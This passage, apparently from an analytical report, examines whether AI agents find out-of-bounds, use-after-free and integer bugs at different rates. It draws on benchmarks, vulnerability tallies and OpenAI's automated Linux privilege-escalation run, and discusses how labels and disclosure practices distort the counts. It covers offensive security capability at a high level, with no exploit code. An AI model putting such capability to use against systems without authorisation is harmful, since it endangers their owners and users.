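Wang, Shi and colleagues report that their agents found 34 previously unknown bugs during the original CyberGym work, mostly in a search of 431 projects without descriptions. Seven were out-of-bounds accesses, one was a double-free, and the other 26 were null pointers, wild addresses and stack exhaustion. If agents found bounds and lifetime errors in the same proportions as CyberGym's crash types, eight such finds would include 1.3 lifetime errors on average. The single double-free is close to that, though eight bugs are too few to rule out a considerable gap.

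### Seven bugs matched by input size

García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, tested 12 configurations of Alibaba's Qwen models on ten CyberGym tasks. All were small enough to run on a single graphics card. Each configuration attempted each task three times, for 36 runs per task. Seven of the tasks are bounds or lifetime errors by crash class, and none has a crash type that indicates an integer error.

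| Project | Defect | Size of the known crashing input | Runs that succeeded, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| binutils | Heap overflow | 32 bytes | 34 |
| GraphicsMagick | Heap overflow | 17 bytes | 15 |
| libheif | Heap overflow | 817 bytes | 25 |
| Assimp | Heap overflow | 15,170 bytes | 9 |
| OpenSC | Heap overflow | 254,219 bytes | 1 |
| Wt | Double-free | 26 bytes | 25 |
| FreeType | Use-after-free | 242,272 bytes | 2 |

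The models reproduced bounds errors in 47% of runs and lifetime errors in 38%, but the gap disappears among tasks with inputs of similar size. FreeType's use-after-free and OpenSC's overflow both have known inputs of about 250 kilobytes, and the models almost never reproduced either. The double-free in Wt has a known input of 26 bytes, and its success rate falls between those of the two overflows with inputs of similar size. Across all ten tasks, the correlation between input size and success was −0.81.

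The Wt result may be slightly inflated because its source archive happened to include a compiled copy of the program, which let agents test inputs before submitting them. They couldn't do this for the other tasks.

The five overflows also show why the number of bugs matters more than the number of runs. Their success rates range from 3% to 94%, so the average of 47% has a standard error of about 16 points, and more runs on the same five bugs would hardly reduce that error.

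García-Carrasco and colleagues found that the models usually failed while building the input. In almost every run they examined, the model named the right function and explained the bug correctly, though the task description may already have provided much of this information. In 13 of the 36 GraphicsMagick runs, every file the model wrote had a wrong byte in its opening signature. The decoder rejected the files before reaching the bug, so all 13 runs failed. One model submitted 243 such files without detecting the error. This kind of mistake does not depend on whether the bug is a bounds or lifetime error.

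### Where a gap appears

Only the tests by Zhao and colleagues show a clear gap between lifetime and bounds errors, and chance doesn't explain it. Their best unaided result on double-free was 16 of 53 faulty functions (30%), so the true recall could be as high as about 44%. Their lowest recall on any bounds category was 58%. But part of the use-after-free gap came from differences in how readily a reviewer raised an alarm, and all three reviewers used the same underlying model.

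| Test | Lifetime compared with bounds | Integer compared with bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, unaided | Lower recall | Not tested |
| CyberGym, Claude Sonnet 4 | No clear gap; 10 points possible | No integer label |
| García-Carrasco and colleagues | No gap at similar input sizes, but only two lifetime errors | Not tested |
| NLForge | Cannot tell; results mix the classes | Cannot tell |
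| GLM-5.3 on CyberGym | Cannot tell; no breakdown | Cannot tell |
| CyberGym-E2E | Cannot tell; no breakdown | Cannot tell |
| De Wachter and colleagues, pilots | Not tested | Similar yield; recall unknown |
| Semgrep | Not tested | Cannot tell; too few bugs |

The results from Zhao and colleagues and from CyberGym may be compatible. Zhao and colleagues tested whether models notice a bug by asking them if a function was faulty. In CyberGym's main task, the agent is told about the bug and has to trigger it. Models could be worse at noticing lifetime errors than other errors but about equally good at triggering both once they know about them, at least when a fuzzer has already shown that a single input is enough. The two tests also used different models and different code, so this explanation is a guess.

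A tester could check this explanation by running one current model on the same bugs twice, with and without the description. If the explanation is right, the model should do worse on lifetime errors than on the other classes only when it lacks the description. CyberGym already supports both versions of the task, but it would need more lifetime errors and reliable root-cause labels. With those labels, the tester could also count the integer errors in CyberGym.

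## Counting real-world finds by class

Outside a benchmark, nobody has a complete list of a program's bugs, so a tally of finds can't measure recall. If the tally contains few lifetime errors, the model may be bad at finding them, but they may also be rare in that software, hard to confirm, or listed under another name.

### How equal skill produces unequal counts

For one class of error, the number of bugs in a published tally is roughly

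count = *N* × *a* × *s* × *c* × *d*

*N* is the number of such bugs in the software, and *a* is the share of them that are in code the model reads. As before, *s* is the share of the bugs in that code that the model suspects, and *c* is the share of suspected bugs that it can confirm. The last factor, *d*, is the share of confirmed bugs that the finder makes public. Only *s* measures how well the model recognises errors in code.

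Suppose a media player contains 400 bounds errors, 100 lifetime errors and 100 integer errors. A team has a model review the file decoders, which contain half of the bounds and integer errors but only a fifth of the lifetime errors. The model flags half of the bugs of each class in that code. It confirms 80% of the bounds errors it flags, 50% of the lifetime errors and 40% of the integer errors. The team publishes 60% of the confirmed bugs in each class, because developers haven't fixed the rest. Five of the six published integer errors cause out-of-bounds writes and are recorded only as crashes.

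| Stage | Bounds | Lifetime | Integer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the whole program | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| In the decoders | 200 | 20 | 50 |
| Suspected | 100 | 10 | 25 |
| Confirmed | 80 | 5 | 10 |
| Published | 48 | 3 | 6 |
| Published, as labelled | 53 | 3 | 1 |

The model recognised half of each class, but the last row alone could suggest that it is far better at bounds errors. The order can reverse when the same model searches different code. If the player also has a script engine with 40 bounds errors and 80 lifetime errors, the model would confirm 16 of the bounds errors and 20 of the lifetime errors.

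### Tallies that name the class

Few public tallies list bounds, lifetime and integer errors separately. One that does comes from FuzzingBrain, an automated system that competed in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The organisers could measure recall on the bugs they had planted in real programs, but FuzzingBrain's own tally covers bugs that nobody planted, in 26 open-source projects. Its rows add up to 61 bugs. The table below includes this tally and those from earlier sections, using the labels given by their publishers or the crash reports.

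| Bugs | Total | Bounds | Lifetime | Integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's finds, Firefox 148 | 22 | 2 | 13 | 1 |
| Finds credited to other people, Firefox 148 | 26 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| REVELIO, seven projects | 19 | 11 | 0 | 8 |
| FuzzingBrain, 26 projects | 61 | 10 to 14 | None listed | 2 |
| Fuzzer finds in CyberGym | 1,507 | 805 | 155 | No such label |

Lifetime errors make up 59% of Claude's finds in Firefox and none of REVELIO's. The choice of software could explain the difference, but a general weakness at finding lifetime errors can't, because both systems used Claude models from 2026.

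FuzzingBrain lists seven heap overflows, three out-of-bounds reads and four "stack overflows". A stack overflow can mean writing past a local array, which is a bounds error, or running out of stack space through endless recursion, which is not. Another 23 bugs, of more than 13 other types, share a single row. Some of those may be use-after-free or double-free, so the system may have found lifetime errors even though they have no row of their own. The tally also includes Java programs, where ordinary code can't free an object that is still in use.

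Firefox 148 is the only case in the table that compares a model's finds with other people's in the same release. Lifetime errors made up 13 of the model's 22 finds and 4 of the other 26. If each bug were an independent draw from the same mix, the chance of a gap this large would be below 1%, so luck is a poor explanation. But Anthropic's researchers began with the JavaScript engine, and nobody has published where the other finders looked. Comparing only bugs in the same components would be fairer.

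Case studies are an even worse guide to the mix of bug classes. When Anthropic described Mythos Preview's finds, *d* was still below 0.01, and Anthropic could discuss only a few bugs, which developers had fixed quickly and which made good examples. Heelan's find with o3 is no guide either, because the prompt asked for use-after-free bugs.

### Counts of what an attacker could do

The largest recent tallies sort bugs by what an attacker could do with them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares CVEs that the group considers likely AI finds with other CVEs. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that half of the likely AI finds allow remote code execution (running an attacker's code on the machine over a network), compared with 26% of the others.

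These figures can't be converted into counts for each class of error, because bounds, lifetime and integer errors can all allow remote code execution, and so can bugs unrelated to memory. Google's main example of an AI find that attackers exploited, CVE-2026-1731, is a command injection flaw, in which a program passes an outsider's text to the operating system as a command.

Google's researchers think the gap "largely likely reflects how research programs scope and deploy these systems". According to *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026), those programs point agents at critical infrastructure instead of running broad scans. That changes *N* and *a* in the formula, but not *s*.

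The two groups are also hard to separate because CVE records have no standard tag for bugs that AI found, so some AI finds must be counted among the other CVEs. If those finds resemble the known ones, the true figure for bugs found without AI is below 26%, and the real gap is wider than the published one. Cloud providers often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE, so more AI finds are missing from the data.

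*A thousand fewer paths to root* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports a larger count from the Linux kernel, where a single run found and validated 948 local privilege-escalation vulnerabilities, which let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per vulnerability. *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes the steps. Scout agents chose parts of the kernel to audit, analyst agents looked for suspicious code, and triage systems tried to reproduce each bug in a virtual machine, succeeding with 1,724. Other agents then tried to use those bugs to gain full control and succeeded with 948.

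The headline number of 948 therefore leaves out 776 of the 1,724 bugs that OpenAI's system had reproduced. If use-after-free bugs are easier to turn into full control than out-of-bounds reads, they will make up a larger share of the 948 than of the 1,724. The 69 public exploits that Li and colleagues examined are similarly selective, because they cover only bugs that people chose to exploit and managed to. More than half used a lifetime error, but lifetime errors may be a much smaller share of all the bugs in Linux and Android.

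A smaller kernel project at Microsoft shows how the total depends on which stage is counted. Zhang (2026) reports in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* that a system codenamed MDASH led to 59 bug reports, 38 merged fixes, 33 CVEs and eight working demonstrations of full control. Any of these could be called the number of vulnerabilities found, and the mix of classes may differ among them. A comparison with OpenAI's project would have to use matching stages, such as Microsoft's eight demonstrations and OpenAI's 948.

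Finding a human baseline for the kernel is becoming harder too. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release*, developers found around 500 vulnerabilities per release at the time of version 6.9, roughly 1,200 for version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for version 7.2. The magazine attributes the rise to more searching, with AI's help, and not to worse code. The full list of kernel bugs from 2026 therefore includes many that AI found, so it doesn't show what people find unaided. Older lists avoid this problem, but they date from before people had fixed the kernel's easier bugs.

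### Securin's comparison

Securin, which sells vulnerability management tools, published a comparison that sorts bugs by type of weakness. Verma (2026), in *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, compared 186 CVEs publicly credited to AI with all 40,323 CVEs from 2026, and with the 1,654 of those that had a public exploit. Verma concluded that AI finds a different kind of bug, with far more memory corruption and far less injection. But the article's summary and body give different figures.

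| Share of CWE labels | AI finds | With a public exploit | All 2026 CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption, summary | 50.1% | 9.8% | 18.4% |
| Memory corruption, body | 57.7% | 9.5% | 19.0% |
| Injection, summary | 4.2% | 31.0% | 23.0% |
| Injection, body | 3.8% | 24.3% | 20.1% |

Verma doesn't explain the differences. The article's count of AI finds also changes from 186 to 185, and some of its arithmetic is wrong. According to the summary, AI finds are five times as likely to have a public exploit, but the percentages beside that claim, 15.6% and 4.10%, give a ratio of 3.8. The article may combine two versions of the same analysis.

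The main contrast remains despite these problems. Memory corruption is 2.7 times as common among the AI finds on one set of figures and 3.0 times on the other. But this may only reflect which software was searched. For example, if 30% of all CVEs are in C and C++ programs, 60% of those are memory corruption, and other languages contribute almost none, then memory corruption makes up 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of all CVEs. If 90% of AI search effort goes into C and C++ and finds bugs there in the usual proportions, memory corruption makes up 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the AI finds. These invented numbers come close to Securin's without assuming that the model is better at finding some classes of bug than others.

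The percentages count CWE labels, not bugs. An integer overflow that leads to an out-of-bounds write adds two labels if the bug's record lists both mistakes and one if it lists only the write. Verma also doesn't divide memory corruption into bounds and lifetime errors or give a figure for integer errors. So even if one of the two percentages is right, it provides no evidence about whether models find some of these classes better than others.

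### How reliable the labels are

One could get a better tally by classifying the bugs again from their fixes instead of using the published labels. Li and colleagues built a system for this called DualLM, which sorts security patches into out-of-bounds, use-after-free (including double-free) and other. It combines a large language model, which reads the developer's description and the changed lines, with a smaller model trained on selected parts of the surrounding code.

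DualLM was right on 87.4% of a carefully checked set of Linux patches, compared with about 66% for TreeVul, an older tool that reads only the changed lines. On another 5,140 recent kernel patches, DualLM flagged 111 as fixing an out-of-bounds or use-after-free bug. The researchers confirmed 90 of these by hand, so roughly one in five was wrong.

Even random mislabelling can distort a tally, because it moves more bugs out of the common class than into it. Suppose a set contains 700 bounds errors and 300 lifetime errors, and a classifier assigns 12.6% of each to the other class. The tally will be 700 × 0.874 + 300 × 0.126 ≈ 650 bounds errors and 350 lifetime errors, so the lifetime share rises from 30% to 35%. That five-point error matters when the gap between classes may be ten percentage points or less.

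Labels also depend on how developers describe their fixes. In a set of 227 kernel security bugs, Li and colleagues found that about 91% of the fixes had a title or message that named the type of bug or hinted at it. Such descriptions help a classifier, but it can mislabel a bug when the developer describes the crash instead of the mistake that caused it.

Bug reports from ordinary users are harder to sort than patches. Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, collected 87,934 bug reports and CVEs from seven database systems, covering 2015 to 2025. They judged that there were too many to classify by hand and that keyword matching was unreliable, partly because many people who file such reports are not experts. A search for "overflow" would return buffer overflows, integer overflows and stack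 overflows, but would miss a report from a user who wrote only that the server crashed on a certain query.

Meignan--Masson and colleagues had a language model, GPT-OSS 120B, classify each item three times, and accepted a memory-safety bug only if all three answers agreed. This gave 6,859 bugs, or 7.8% of the total. They call their results estimates because they didn't check the labels against known answers and because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. A model that wrongly flags 10% of harmless reports would flag the same harmless report all three times in only 0.1% of cases if its mistakes were independent, but in 10% if it always repeated them. The study doesn't divide the bugs into bounds and lifetime errors.

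Disclosure practices can affect these counts. Memory-safety bugs make up 10.8% of the reports for MariaDB but only 2.9% of those for MySQL, although MariaDB began as a copy of MySQL's code. Meignan--Masson and colleagues point out that MySQL's developers hide security-sensitive reports, which may have lowered MySQL's share. The two projects have also developed separately for years, so hidden reports may not explain the whole difference.

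Experts can also disagree about a single bug. Red Hat reviewed a report of a use-after-free in the Linux kernel's futex code, which lets threads wait for one another, and found it unclear how anyone could trigger it. Red Hat also examined a bug in a wraparound check in io_uring, the kernel's interface for fast input and output. It accepted that the code was wrong but decided that the bug could cause instability at worst, so it would not treat the bug as a CVE for its products. The finder could count one lifetime error and one integer error, while a tally of Red Hat's CVEs would leave out at least the integer error.

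### Where integer errors go

Integer errors are the easiest of the three classes to undercount. AddressSanitizer would report the truncation in `load_items` as a heap overflow. If the bug tracker uses that report as the title and whoever writes the CVE record picks the matching CWE number, the bug will be counted as a bounds error. That label is accurate, because the program did write out of bounds, but it leaves out the truncation that caused the write.

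Reading the fix may not reveal the integer error. The simplest repair widens `total` to 32 bits, which changes the size of the allocation. Li and colleagues treat a recalculated size as a typical sign of an out-of-bounds fix, and their system has no integer category. Even a perfect classifier using their three categories would therefore have to put the bug under out-of-bounds or other.

Broader labels reveal less about the type of error. Meignan--Masson and colleagues had their model record the main consequence of each database bug, and for about 87% of the memory-safety bugs this was a crash. That label could describe either a truncated index or a dangling pointer. SEC-bench's *OpenAI Codex (v0.115.0) + GPT-5.4 (xhigh)*, a page of benchmark results for one agent, lists five consecutive bugs with the crash label DCHECK, the name of an assertion in Google's browser code. Two are out-of-bounds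 reads, one is an out-of-bounds write, and two are type confusions, in which a program treats one kind of object as another.

In a small set, the totals can depend heavily on whether bugs are counted by crash class or by root cause. Big Sleep's two SQLite bugs are both bounds errors by crash class, but one of them, the truncated column index, is an integer error by root cause. A tally of crashes would list the OpenBSD bug only as a null-pointer failure, outside all three classes. FuzzingBrain's tally includes six null-pointer bugs and two cases of excessive memory allocation. A wrong size or count could have caused some of these, so the tally's two integer overflows are best read as a minimum.

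Some integer errors are never counted because they cause no crash. AddressSanitizer would not detect a wrong invoice total caused by wraparound, for example. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that logic bugs, in which software breaks one of its own implicit rules, also rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of finding logic bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best.

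A team can also overcount serious integer errors if it uses UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which will report some that do little harm. Its count isn't comparable with one from a team that records an error only when it causes a bad memory access.

### Estimating recall from overlap

Two independent searches of the same code can provide something that a single tally can't. Suppose other people found *n* lifetime errors in a program, and a model that didn't know about them found *m* of the same bugs. Then

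estimated recall = *m* / *n*

The bugs that people found serve as a sample of all the bugs that exist, so estimating a model's recall doesn't require knowing the total. If people found 60 bounds errors and 40 lifetime errors, and the model found 30 and 20 of those, its estimated recall is 50% on both classes, even if its complete list contains 300 bounds errors and only 30 lifetime errors.

*OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a third of the flaws the model found were being publicly discussed. This is the share of the model's finds that other people also knew about, so it gives some information about their recall rather than the model's. Estimating the model's recall would require, for each class, a list of comparable flaws that others had found and the number of those that the model also found.

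The estimate is too high if people and models tend to find the same easy bugs. It can also mislead a comparison between classes if this tendency is stronger for one class. For example, people and models might both find the out-of-bounds accesses that AddressSanitizer catches immediately, but find different races between threads. The searches also have to cover the same version of the code, because one team can't find a bug that the other has already fixed.

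Microsoft and OpenAI both searched the Linux kernel in 2026, so their results might allow a first estimate of recall for each class, which a simple count of finds does not measure. This would require the root cause of each of Microsoft's 59 reports, the kernel version each team searched, and a list of the 1,724 bugs that OpenAI's system reproduced. The estimates would be rough because the 59 reports would be divided among several classes.
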